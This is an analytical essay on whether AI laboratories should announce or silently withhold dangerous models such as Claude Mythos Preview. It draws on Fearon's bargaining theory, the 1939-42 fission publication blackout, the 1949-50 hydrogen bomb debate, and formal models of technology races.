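# Whether announcing a withheld dangerous AI model helps or harms security

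## The choice between announcing a withheld model and keeping silent

AI laboratories, the companies that train the most capable AI models, sometimes withhold a finished model, meaning that they do not make it generally available because of the harm it could do. The usual worry is misuse, since a model that can find flaws in software and write working attacks on them would help criminals as readily as engineers. A laboratory may still use a withheld model itself, or let only chosen organisations use it, which is called restricted access. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, reported heavy internal use of its withheld Claude Mythos Preview and also opened the model to certain customers.

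A laboratory with a model it considers dangerous must decide whether to release it and whether to tell the public about it. If the laboratory releases the model, anyone can use it and find out what it can do. Under announced withholding, the laboratory keeps the model back but says publicly that it exists and why it is not for sale. Under silent withholding, the public learns neither that the model exists nor what it can do. Anthropic chose announced withholding in April 2026, when it published a 244-page model card, a document describing a model's abilities. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had never before published a model card for a model it was not selling.

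*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) points out that the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds above which a model needs more safeguards or must stay unreleased, but cover little beyond that. A laboratory that withholds a model must still decide whether to announce it. An announcement may prompt software makers to fix their products and governments to prepare, but it may also convince rivals that such a model can be built.

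Keeping silent also has drawbacks, and the secrecy is temporary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models competing AI firms whose internal capabilities become visible to others only after a lag, which reflects the gap between what firms sell and what they run in-house. During the lag, outsiders plan with outdated information. They lack capability figures for internal models, which, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), would indicate how risky those models may be and how fast progress is inside the laboratories.

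### Why states hide weapons and why they show them

Governments have faced a similar choice with weapons, and political scientists have worked out much of the theory, starting from the question of why wars happen. Both sides lose something by fighting, so two rational governments should be able to find a settlement that each prefers to war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked what stops them. Suppose two states dispute $100 and a war would cost each $20. If each has an even chance of winning, it can expect $30 from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. But if each is certain it will win, each expects $80, and no division of $100 will satisfy both. Rational governments can disagree this much about their chances when they hold private information, meaning that each knows things about its own forces that the other does not.

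Fearon's main question is why governments do not share the information, since sharing it would remove the disagreement. He answers that they have an incentive to misrepresent it. A state can win concessions by exaggerating its strength, and it can protect a surprise attack by hiding that strength. Each side knows this about the other. If a rival softened its demands whenever it heard a certain statement, every state would make that statement, weak or strong, and the rival would learn nothing from it. Statements are more credible when they come with a costly signal, which is a statement or act that others believe because a bluffer would lose too much by making it.

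Japan's position before its war with Russia in 1904 shows how hard it is to convince an opponent of a hidden strength without helping them counter it. Russian leaders were nearly sure of winning and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had a much better intelligence service than Russia and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own army. Fearon notes that most historians think the Japanese government would have accepted a compromise. But simply telling Russian leaders that Japan's troops were good would not have convinced them, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have shown them what to guard against.

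Some weapons lose more value than others when an enemy learns of them. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) contrasts a tank, which still works after the enemy has heard of it, with alleged American cyber and electronic methods of disabling North Korean missiles before launch. Once North Korean engineers understand which weakness a method exploits, they can repair it, and the method may stop working altogether. A military capability that loses much of its value once the adversary knows of it is a clandestine capability. A rival that learns of a capability can respond with a countermeasure, which is a step to blunt it, such as this repair. It can also respond by imitation, which means building the same capability itself, helped or prompted by knowing that it exists. In International Security's podcast *Concealing and Revealing Clandestine Military Capabilities* (2021), Austin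 Long illustrated clandestine capabilities with a software exploit, which a few lines of corrected code can make worthless.

The main reason to reveal a weapon is deterrence, since an enemy cannot fear a weapon it has never heard of, as in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*. A government can announce that it has a weapon without revealing how it works, but the enemy may not believe it, and a demonstration that convinces the enemy may also teach it how to respond. Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, gave the Pentagon's rule in 2016: "We will reveal for deterrence, and we will conceal for war-fighting advantage." Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, finds the dilemma less stark because a state can show what a weapon does while hiding the technical data behind it. Sometimes a state even wants the enemy to develop a countermeasure, and the Washington think tank CSBA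 has raised the possibility of disclosing secret capabilities to draw an adversary into spending on defence.

Silently withholding a model is closer to clandestine activity than to covert action, because outsiders do not know that there is anything to ask about. Everyday speech mixes the two terms, but clandestine activity is itself hidden, whereas covert action is state activity abroad whose sponsor means to stay hidden or unacknowledged. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine, 2022) gives the American legal definition of covert action, which covers attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions in other countries. The effects may be plain to everyone, as they were when the Central Intelligence Agency orchestrated the overthrow of Iran's government in 1953.

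### How a laboratory differs from a state

A government with a secret exploit wants to avoid prompting countermeasures, because it needs the flaw to stay open in its enemy's systems. A laboratory that fears misuse of its model hopes to prompt them, because it wants everyone to fix the flaws the model can find, especially zero-days, which have no fix yet because the software's makers don't know about them. The laboratory may want even its competitors' products fixed. Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models, were among the companies that got early access to Mythos Preview, as Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* recounts, while Chinese and Russian companies got none. A public announcement also reaches companies without access, but it gives them only a warning, not a tool.

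Deterrence gives a laboratory little reason to announce a withheld model, because the laboratory cannot retaliate against a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service and so has no credible threat to make. Its home government might gain some deterrence from the model, but the laboratory would not control how the government used it.

A private laboratory has customers and investors. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models its aim as profit minus χ times the harm its release policy causes, where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory counts as its own. A planner acting for society would count all of it. Commey applies this to release, but the profit motive also bears on announcements, because calling a model too dangerous to sell also advertises it. Outsiders therefore have Fearon's reason to discount the claim, which is that the laboratory has an incentive to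 misrepresent. The lost sales make the claim more credible than an ordinary boast, though a laboratory gives up less than it seems to if it expects to sell the model, or a safer successor, a few months later. For defence contractors, profit favours secrecy. E.J. Herold, who worked for both IBM and NATO, told the International Security podcast that such firms guard secrets closely because their government clients want them to. A laboratory that sells to the public has no single client of that kind.

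A laboratory also does not control how long its lead lasts. The defensive window, the time between a capability's first appearance and its reaching attackers, depends largely on other people's work. 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company was finding "similar results to Anthropic" with its own model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks into one index and placed Mythos Preview around seven months ahead of trend. That is a lead over the field's average pace, so the nearest rival may be less than seven months behind.

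Commey concludes that withholding a model delays only the actors who have no other route to the capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may steal the model, train a copy on its answers, or wait for a comparable foreign release. A volunteer who maintains free software can do few of these things. In Commey's baseline, which uses assumed rather than measured numbers, sophisticated adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute, while defenders take 1.43. Withholding alone can therefore leave defenders behind. Release is not necessarily better, because it also gives the capability to the many opportunists who would never have found a substitute.

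Landolt and colleagues reach a related result by comparing the steps each side must take. An attacker has to find a flaw, build an exploit and strike, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. Giving both sides the new model leaves defenders with the longer process, and an embargo keeps both on the previous model, so neither policy gives defenders a head start. In their analysis, only early access for defenders does that. An announcement can only change how hard people work and on what, because it gives nobody a new capability. It therefore helps security only if it speeds up repair by more than it speeds up attackers.

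### A worked example

An example with invented numbers illustrates the trade-off. Suppose a withheld model can find a certain set of software flaws, and software makers fix them at a constant rate *h* per month. With *h* = 0.05, they fix about 5 percent of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers gain the same capability after *T* months, the share of flaws still open at that point is exp(−*hT*). If the laboratory stays silent and attackers need a year, that share is exp(−0.05 × 12), or 55 percent.

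Now suppose the laboratory announces the model and alarmed software makers double their repair rate to 0.10, but rivals and thieves also try harder, so attackers get the capability after nine months. The share of flaws still open is then exp(−0.10 × 9), or 41 percent, and the announcement has helped even though defenders had three fewer months.

If *h*′ is the repair rate after an announcement and *T*′ is the new arrival date, the announcement leaves fewer flaws open when *h*′*T*′ is larger than *hT*. It therefore stops helping once it brings the attackers' arrival forward by more than *T*(1 − *h*/*h*′) months, which here is 12 × (1 − 0.5), or six months.

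| Case | Repair rate per month | Months until attackers have the capability | Share of flaws still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.05 | 12 | 55% |
| Announcement, repair doubles | 0.10 | 9 | 41% |
| Announcement, repair doubles | 0.10 | 6 | 55% |
| Announcement, repair doubles | 0.10 | 4 | 67% |
| Announcement, repair rises by a fifth | 0.06 | 9 | 58% |

The last row matters most for judging real cases. If the news raises the repair rate only from 0.05 to 0.06, the limit shrinks from six months to two, and a three-month acceleration that was a net benefit becomes a net loss. An announcement that leads to no extra repair does harm if it speeds up attackers at all.

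Nobody knows *T* in advance, so Commey treats the arrival of a substitute as a random event with a constant chance per unit of time. The expected share of flaws still open is then 1/(1 + *hT*), where *T* is now the average wait. Silence leaves 62.5 percent of the flaws open, and the announcement leaves 52.6 percent. The gap narrows because the substitute sometimes arrives early, but the six-month limit does not change.

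The example also credits the announcement with the whole rise in repair. Some of that rise might come from restricted access, which a laboratory could in principle arrange without telling the public, and only the rest counts in favour of announcing. Publishing fixes also carries some risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that a patch closes. Landolt and colleagues report that this now takes hours, down from days or weeks. Faster patching therefore puts users who are slow to install updates at greater risk.

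The value of *h*′ depends on whether the announcement is credible. If software makers take it for marketing, the repair rate will not change, while rivals who do believe it get to work. The formula includes the date on which attackers gain the capability but not the number of people who want it, which an announcement can raise (an attention hazard) even if the date stays fixed. It also omits deterrence, which matters little for a laboratory but would matter a lot for a state.

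Racing is harder to account for, because an announcement may change how carefully rivals build as well as how fast. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models teams that can skimp on safety to finish first, and finds that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) qualifies this with a model in which two states each choose a level of safety, and every unit of safety takes a unit off performance. When capabilities become public, the states compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut safety drastically if they turn out to be close. On balance, public knowledge is less risky than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small lead nearly guarantees victory. Much of the disagreement probably arises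 because the 2016 paper assumes that the best performer always wins, which is the most decisive race possible. If Altman's remark was accurate, the leading AI laboratories were close together in 2026, and in the 2023 model disclosure leads close rivals to cut safety.

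## Physicists stop publishing on nuclear fission, 1939 to 1942

In 1939 and 1940 a small group of physicists tried to keep a dangerous discovery quiet without any government telling them to. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin had found that uranium atoms split when struck by neutrons, the uncharged particles in atomic nuclei. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further atoms, and the resulting chain reaction might drive a power station or a bomb. In January 1939 nobody knew whether each split released more than one.

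Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about chain reactions for years before anyone knew of fission. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his campaign for secrecy from letters and interviews. In 1935 Szilard had proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries, but British physicists found the idea alien to science. When he raised secrecy again in 1939 with Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men believed they were being cautious. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and wanted to play down the possibility, while Szilard wanted to assume it would work and take precautions.

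### Why the French published

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the main French group, that physicists might have to stop publishing on fission and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie, describing his own work on uranium, but did not mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when the French group reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and Fermi had just agreed, against his principles, to have the *Physical Review* delay their papers.

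Szilard thought secrecy could still help because nobody had published how many neutrons each fission releases, which determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. At the end of March, his friends cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Access would be restricted to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark, which would circulate the manuscripts among themselves. Leading British physicists and a Washington group also working on fission supported the plan, as did Niels Bohr, despite his doubts.

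Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science, but Weart also records practical motives. The French expected competitors to publish if they did not, and they needed the credit to raise money for work on nuclear power. They doubted that everyone would keep to a pact whose only visible backers were two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, or that privately circulated papers would stay out of Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news agency had also wrongly reported that the Washington group had already announced the French result, so it no longer seemed secret. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, instead attributes the refusal to a letter already printed in the *Physical Review*.

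On 22 April 1939 *Nature* published the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, so the estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was. Many physicists accepted the estimate. George Thomson warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office in Berlin. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union as well.

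### How American journals fell silent

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Americans kept publishing, and Szilard tried to stop them one paper at a time. He held back his own calculations for a nuclear reactor in February 1940 and persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. In May, Louis Turner of Princeton sent him a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that could itself split. The element was plutonium, and Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it. Szilard persuaded him to delay publication too.

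This approach depended on every author seeing the danger. On 15 June 1940 the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process but not connected it with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested. By then Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin was asking journal editors to send him fission papers before printing them. Smyth dates Breit's proposal to April 1940, while Weart dates it to about the start of June. Within a few weeks his committee controlled all American publication on fission. It let harmless papers through, circulated sensitive ones among a limited group of researchers, and promised to publish them eventually with their original dates. The promise addressed one of the French objections, since authors no longer had to give up credit.

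### Graphite and the German reactor

The best-known evidence that the silence worked concerns graphite. A natural-uranium reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. The main candidates were graphite, a form of carbon, and heavy water, which was very scarce. In April 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption at 3.0 millibarns, low enough for a reactor. Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the number. Fermi lost his temper, but a senior Columbia colleague eventually got him to agree.

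In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen in Heidelberg measured carbon's neutron absorption at 7.5 millibarns, give or take 1. A German colleague had calculated that a chain reaction was impossible above 7.8. Bothe judged graphite unsuitable, and the German programme concentrated on heavy water but never obtained enough of it. Weart thought that publishing Fermi's number might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

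Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, give good reasons to doubt this. They reran Bothe's experiment in a modern simulation and put the true value for pure carbon at 3.15 millibarns. Fermi had come close, almost certainly by mistake. American physicists who repeated the measurement in 1942 got 4.9. Bothe overestimated the absorption, but his graphite was poor because it contained about seven parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, detected the boron only a few months later. In a February 1942 review, the German army acknowledged the impurity but still rejected graphite because it considered purer carbon practically impossible to make.

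For Germany that was probably true. American physicists solved the problem after they learned of an unusually pure petroleum coke from a Pennsylvania oil company, and the War Production Board then took over the capacity of the largest graphite manufacturer. German industry had lost its imports of American petroleum coke in January 1940, and its steelworks were short of coke of any kind. The army was also losing interest in anything that would not help soon. According to Gottstein, the Germans gave up the bomb project because it looked extremely expensive, slow and useless for winning the war.

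Bothe would have known from Fermi's number that the fault lay in his sample and not in carbon itself. German chemists might then have looked harder for pure graphite in 1940, but they would have met the same shortages, and one attempt to drive out boron by heating had already failed. The silence therefore probably made little difference to the German reactor. It also hindered friendly scientists. The French physicists who fled to England in 1940 favoured heavy water, and Weart notes that the British followed them and regarded carbon as an unlikely choice.

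### Flyorov's letter to Stalin

The best-known evidence that the silence itself revealed secret work comes from the Soviet Union. In 1940, Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being struck by a neutron. In the popular account, which Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* repeats, Flyorov was serving in the army in 1942 when he came across some foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear physics. He concluded that the West was secretly building a bomb and wrote to Stalin.

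His inference was correct, and the gap was not hard to see. TIME reported that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of the country's research journals and that the *Physical Review* now came out monthly instead of twice a month. Flyorov may also have had a personal reason to notice. Igor Golovin, a veteran of the Soviet project, thought the lack of any American response to the 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way, according to an American physicist quoted by the bookseller Ptak. This account is third-hand, but it fits the rest of the story.

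The claim that the letter started the Soviet project is much weaker. According to a 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books, Flyorov was already pressing for nuclear research before he noticed that papers were missing, and their absence only made him more determined. He wrote to Stalin in April 1942. In September 1941, a Soviet spy in London had already reported Britain's decision to build a bomb, according to a 1995 summary of Holloway's work by Carnegie Corporation of New York.

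Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history from Flyorov's own institute, find that by October 1941 Soviet intelligence held the text of a report by Britain's Maud Committee, which analysed the military use of atomic energy and recommended how to proceed. They also report that nobody knows what became of the originals of Flyorov's letters to the government, though one reached Sergei Kaftanov, the State Defence Committee's representative for science. Flyorov did get some kind of hearing, because in June 1942 a government commission ordered that he and other physicists be recalled from the army.

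On 28 September 1942 the State Defence Committee ordered the Academy of Sciences to resume work on uranium. *Kurchatov Institute for science of the Great Victory* (Kovalchuk, Fedoseeva and Yatsishina, 2025) credits the decision to the opinions of several scientists, supported by intelligence. Any such division of credit calls for some caution, because *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* (Holloway, 1996) describes bitter arguments over it among Russian scientists and intelligence veterans. But the dates make it unlikely that the letter was the main cause. The crash programme began later, after the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945.

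Soviet physicists had also learned much from Western papers before publication stopped. In February 1941, Maslov urged military work on uranium in *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*, citing recent research, most of it published abroad. According to *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, French and American measurements of the number of neutrons released per fission helped persuade Soviet physicists that a chain reaction was possible, although Flyorov and a colleague had also measured the number. By the time Breit's committee began work, it was too late to hide the importance of fission.

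### What a watcher learns from silence

Flyorov could draw his conclusion because he expected papers. The strength of such an inference depends on how often papers usually appeared. Suppose papers on a subject normally appear at random at an average rate of *λ* per month. The chance of seeing none for *t* months is exp(−*λt*) if nothing unusual is happening, and 1 if a secret project has stopped them all. By Bayes' rule for updating beliefs on evidence, the silence multiplies the odds that a project exists by exp(*λt*).

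In an example with invented numbers, an observer who initially sees a 1 percent chance of a secret project, and who is used to one paper a month, should be about 80 percent sure of the project after six months of silence. If papers had appeared only once every ten months, the same silence should raise the figure to just under 2 percent. Silence therefore protects best when it begins before anyone is watching. Szilard's 1935 proposal would have met that condition, but by 1940 physicists in several countries were reading American journals for the next result on fission.

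Innocent explanations weaken the inference. If there was a 10 percent chance that the field would have gone quiet anyway, the watcher who was used to monthly papers ends up only about 9 percent sure that the research had become secret. In 1942 an innocent explanation was plausible, because Soviet nuclear research had itself largely stopped when physicists moved to war work. Flyorov was right, but someone who knew less about the subject could reasonably have dismissed the silence.

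The absence of fission papers could suggest to Soviet physicists that Americans were working on a bomb, but it gave them no technical help. It did not reveal, for example, that carbon would serve as a moderator or that a reactor would make plutonium. Soviet physicists had to work such things out or get them from spies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British and American projects, told the Soviets how to detonate a plutonium bomb, which no publication policy could have prevented.

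An AI laboratory that has released a stronger model every few months is in much the same position as the *Physical Review* in 1940. If it silently withholds the next model, rivals who follow its releases will notice the gap. A single late model is weak evidence of withholding, because training runs fail and computing power runs short, but a long gap is stronger evidence if the laboratory is plainly still training models. An omission within a release can reveal more than a delay. If a laboratory has always published its models' scores on hacking tests and suddenly leaves them out, rivals will guess which ability it is hiding.

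A laboratory can make its silence less revealing by releasing a weaker model on schedule, or by never having had a regular schedule. Unannounced internal models attract little notice while public releases continue. But once rivals infer that a dangerous model exists, they have much of the encouragement an announcement would have given them. Volunteers who maintain free software probably do not study release dates, so they get no warning. In the earlier worked example, this means the attackers arrive sooner while the repair rate stays the same.

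## The American decision on the hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1950

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, ending the American monopoly. Some American officials wanted to respond with a far more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb, then often called the Super. An atomic bomb splits heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to heat forms of hydrogen until their nuclei fuse. Nobody yet had a workable design. Lewis Strauss was a member of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons programme. On 5 October he wrote to his colleagues that it was time for "a quantum jump". According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, he wanted a commitment comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bombs.

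The commission's scientific advisers recommended instead that the United States decline to build the weapon and say so publicly. Unlike the biological weapons that the country renounced in 1969, the hydrogen bomb did not yet exist, though the advisers expected American scientists to be able to make it.

### What the advisers proposed

The General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, met on 29 and 30 October 1949 with eight of its nine members present. They asked for more atomic bombs, including smaller ones for the battlefield, and for research on "boosting", which uses a little fusion to make an atomic bomb more efficient. But none of them would endorse a high-priority programme for the Super, the proposed hydrogen bomb, even though they thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. They expected the bomb to be some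 hundreds of times as powerful as existing ones and able to damage hundreds of square miles. Its power would have no natural upper limit, since designers could always add more deuterium, a cheap heavy form of hydrogen.

The committee asked the government to declassify enough information for a public statement. The statement would name deuterium as the main source of energy, describe the scale of the destruction and say that the United States did not wish to develop the weapon. It would also explain that nobody could explore the weapon without building and testing it. It would leave out how to ignite the fuel and the role of tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen, in igniting it.

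The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and the chemist James Conant, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build a super bomb, which they wrote "should never be produced". If the Soviet Union built one, they argued, America's stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. They hoped to set limits on total war "by example" and thought mankind would be better off without a demonstration that such a weapon could work.

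Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, in a separate opinion, condemned the weapon more harshly than the majority did, as "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to a proposal that the president declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to join "a solemn pledge" not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because available instruments would very probably detect the tests of a country that broke it.

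The majority's "never" was less firm than it looked. At his 1954 security clearance hearing, Oppenheimer testified that the committee had told the commission its opposition could not be "unqualified and permanent", as Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported. A Soviet official reading an American renunciation in 1950 would have had good reason to wonder how long it would last.

### Truman's order and the tests that followed

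The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* records that the commissioners passed the question to President Truman, writing that they could not finally resolve it themselves. The argument stayed largely secret until January 1950. On 18 January the New York Times ran a long article about the weapon, and on 29 January the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee said that the country should go ahead with it, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*. By then Truman could hardly have kept the matter quiet.

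In his *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* of 31 January 1950, Truman said that on his orders the Atomic Energy Commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", and that these included the hydrogen bomb. He said the work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for the international control of atomic energy. The statement gave no technical details. "Continue" was an understatement, because Truman's directives started a major new programme.

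| Date | Country | Test | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 1952 | United States | Mike, the first large fusion explosion | 10 megatons |
| November 1952 | United States | King, a very large bomb using fission alone | 500 kilotons |
| 12 August 1953 | Soviet Union | RDS-6s, a layered bomb using some fusion | about 400 kilotons |
| 1 March 1954 | United States | Bravo, a design readily adaptable for delivery by aircraft | 15 megatons |
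| 22 November 1955 | Soviet Union | RDS-37, the first Soviet two-stage bomb | megaton range, deliberately halved |

The Soviet government reacted quickly to Truman's statement. According to Goncharov, in *The Race Accelerates* (1996), the committee in charge of the Soviet atomic project discussed the hydrogen bomb within four days. On 26 February the Council of Ministers ordered a one-megaton bomb by 1954 and the production of tritium for it.

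Truman's announcement may have sped up the Soviet programme, but it did not start it. *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program* (1996), a companion article by Goncharov, traces Soviet interest to 1945, when spies sent reports of American work and the London Times quoted a physicist as saying that a bomb a hundred times more powerful was now possible. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs handed over a detailed description of an American design. Soviet leaders took it as evidence that the Americans might be close to major advances, and that June they made the hydrogen bomb an official project. The Soviets had therefore been imitating American work for more than a year and a half when Truman spoke. The public statement that Oppenheimer's committee wanted would have revealed little, since Soviet intelligence had learned of tritium's special properties in 1945.

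American tests probably helped the Soviet programme more than American statements did. A month after the Mike test, Lavrenti Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, told its scientists to "marshal every effort" on their own bomb. By early 1954 the scientists had proved that one of their designs could not work, and they saw little promise in enlarging the layered bomb of 1953. Accounts of the Bravo test convinced them that an effective method existed, and the only candidate left was a two-stage bomb, in which an atomic explosion compresses a separate charge of fusion fuel. In March and April 1954 they worked out how to use radiation to compress the fuel, as the Americans already had.

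In this respect, announcing a finished AI model is more like the Bravo test than the advisers' proposal. Oppenheimer's committee wanted to speak before anyone had shown that the weapon could work, and so avoid the demonstration altogether, whereas a laboratory announces its model after it has succeeded. Even if the laboratory reveals nothing about its methods, the news helps rivals, especially those who have already tried several approaches and don't know whether to persist with the last one.

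### Would the Soviet Union have held back?

Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975) that the United States could safely have followed its advisers and given up the Super, even if Soviet scientists had pressed on with theirs. He supposed that the United States would have kept improving its atomic bombs. The Soviet test of August 1953 would have taken place as it did, but the United States would already have had the King bomb, which was at least as powerful as the Soviet device and used no fusion.

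York thought Soviet designers would most probably have needed until 1957 or 1958 to build a true superbomb without Mike's example or its fallout to analyse. He thought the Americans, alarmed by the 1953 Soviet test, would have built one first. In his "worst plausible" case, the Soviets would still have had a superbomb in November 1955. He estimated that an American crash programme begun in August 1953 would have produced one between September 1955 and April 1956. A few months either way would have mattered little, because building a large arsenal after a first test takes years and the United States had more production capacity.

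York also thought a delay might have led to a much better outcome by leaving the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who were more interested in limiting arms than Truman and Stalin had been. He put the odds of success at much less than even, but thought the possible benefit was worth a small risk.

Goncharov's account, which draws on Soviet documents, supports York's belief that American tests spurred Soviet work, but it makes the long delay he expected less certain. Soviet physicists began looking for a two-stage design before Mike. In January 1954, six weeks before Bravo, two of them sketched one, but they had not yet thought of using radiation for the compression. Without Bravo, that step might have taken them anywhere from months to years. York's worst case therefore deserves more weight than he gave it, though he thought the country would have remained safe even then. That judgement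 depends mainly on the Americans detecting the 1953 Soviet test and reacting strongly to it, which is a fair assumption given how they reacted to the 1949 test.

Andrei Sakharov, who conceived the layered bomb and later became a dissident, doubted that American restraint would have achieved anything with Stalin's government. In a passage quoted in EncycloSearch's *Andrei Sakharov*, he wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen an American renunciation "either as a clever feint, or as the manifestation of stupidity", and would have gone ahead with their own bomb in either case. The suspicion of a feint follows from Fearon's argument about misrepresentation, since a government secretly building the Super would also have had reason to renounce it in public.

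Sakharov was judging with hindsight, and the group he joined in 1948 was not allowed to see intelligence reports, so he could not closely observe how Stalin weighed them. Some direct evidence comes from 1945, when Beria sent a physicist to ask Niels Bohr, just back from America, about reports of a superbomb. Bohr replied that he believed a bomb made of some new substance was "unreal". Goncharov writes that the answer did little to convince the project's directors that they could dismiss the reports, but that it strengthened their view that they should concentrate on the atomic bomb first.

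York and Sakharov can both be right, since York assumed that the Soviet Union would not reciprocate and argued only that the United States could tolerate this. Sakharov's judgement weakens the majority's hope of leading by example more than it weakens the Fermi-Rabi pledge, which relied on detection and retaliation as well as trust. It is also weak evidence of how Stalin's successors would have responded, and York's best outcome depended on them. An AI laboratory's rivals can interpret announced withholding in the same two ways, as a marketing trick or as a mistake that leaves customers for them to take. However, the laboratory can let outsiders test the model, so its claim to have one is easier to check than a promise not to build something.

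### Models of technology races

The two sides in Washington disagreed about how bad it would be to finish second, and formal models of technology races show why this matters. Armstrong and colleagues give each team a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster that hurts everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

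Armstrong and colleagues compare three conditions: teams know nobody's capability, not even their own; each team knows only its own; or every team knows everyone's. For each condition, they use the model to find the equilibrium, meaning the safety levels at which no team could gain by changing its own level while the others kept theirs.

With two teams, *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, both teams choose complete safety if neither knows its own capability or the other's, because a shortcut would improve their chance of winning too little to justify the added risk. If each team knows only its own capability, *c*, its equilibrium safety level is *c*/2, so weaker teams take more risk.

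If both teams' capabilities are public, the leader chooses its safety level based on the gap between them. Suppose the teams have capabilities of 1.2 and 1.0. The weaker team could drop all precautions and score 1.0, so the leader cannot set its safety level above 0.2 without risking a loss, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. With capabilities of 1.8 and 0.4, the leader can be completely safe and still win.

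| Capabilities of the two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 and 1.0 | 0% | 40% | 80% |
| 1.8 and 0.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Average over all possible pairs | 0% | 33% | 42% |

On average, then, public information is the most dangerous condition in this example, but the ranking depends on the numbers chosen. With *μ* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.5, so that shortcuts matter more than skill and losing is less bad, the same formulas give a risk of 50 percent with no information, 78 percent with private information and 67 percent with public information. Having no information is still safest, but if teams already know their own strength, disclosure reduces the risk.

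Emery-Xu and colleagues drop the assumption that the state with the higher score always wins. If *k* is a state's score, meaning its capability minus its safety, the first of two states wins with probability exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)), where *m* measures how decisive the race is. In their main example, with high enmity, public knowledge becomes more dangerous than private knowledge once *m* passes about 6. At that value, a state leading by 0.1 wins 65 percent of the time, and one leading by 0.5 wins 95 percent of the time. Below that value, evenly matched states still cut safety, but they cut it less as *m* falls because a shortcut adds less to their chance of winning. As *m* approaches 0, they take no risk.

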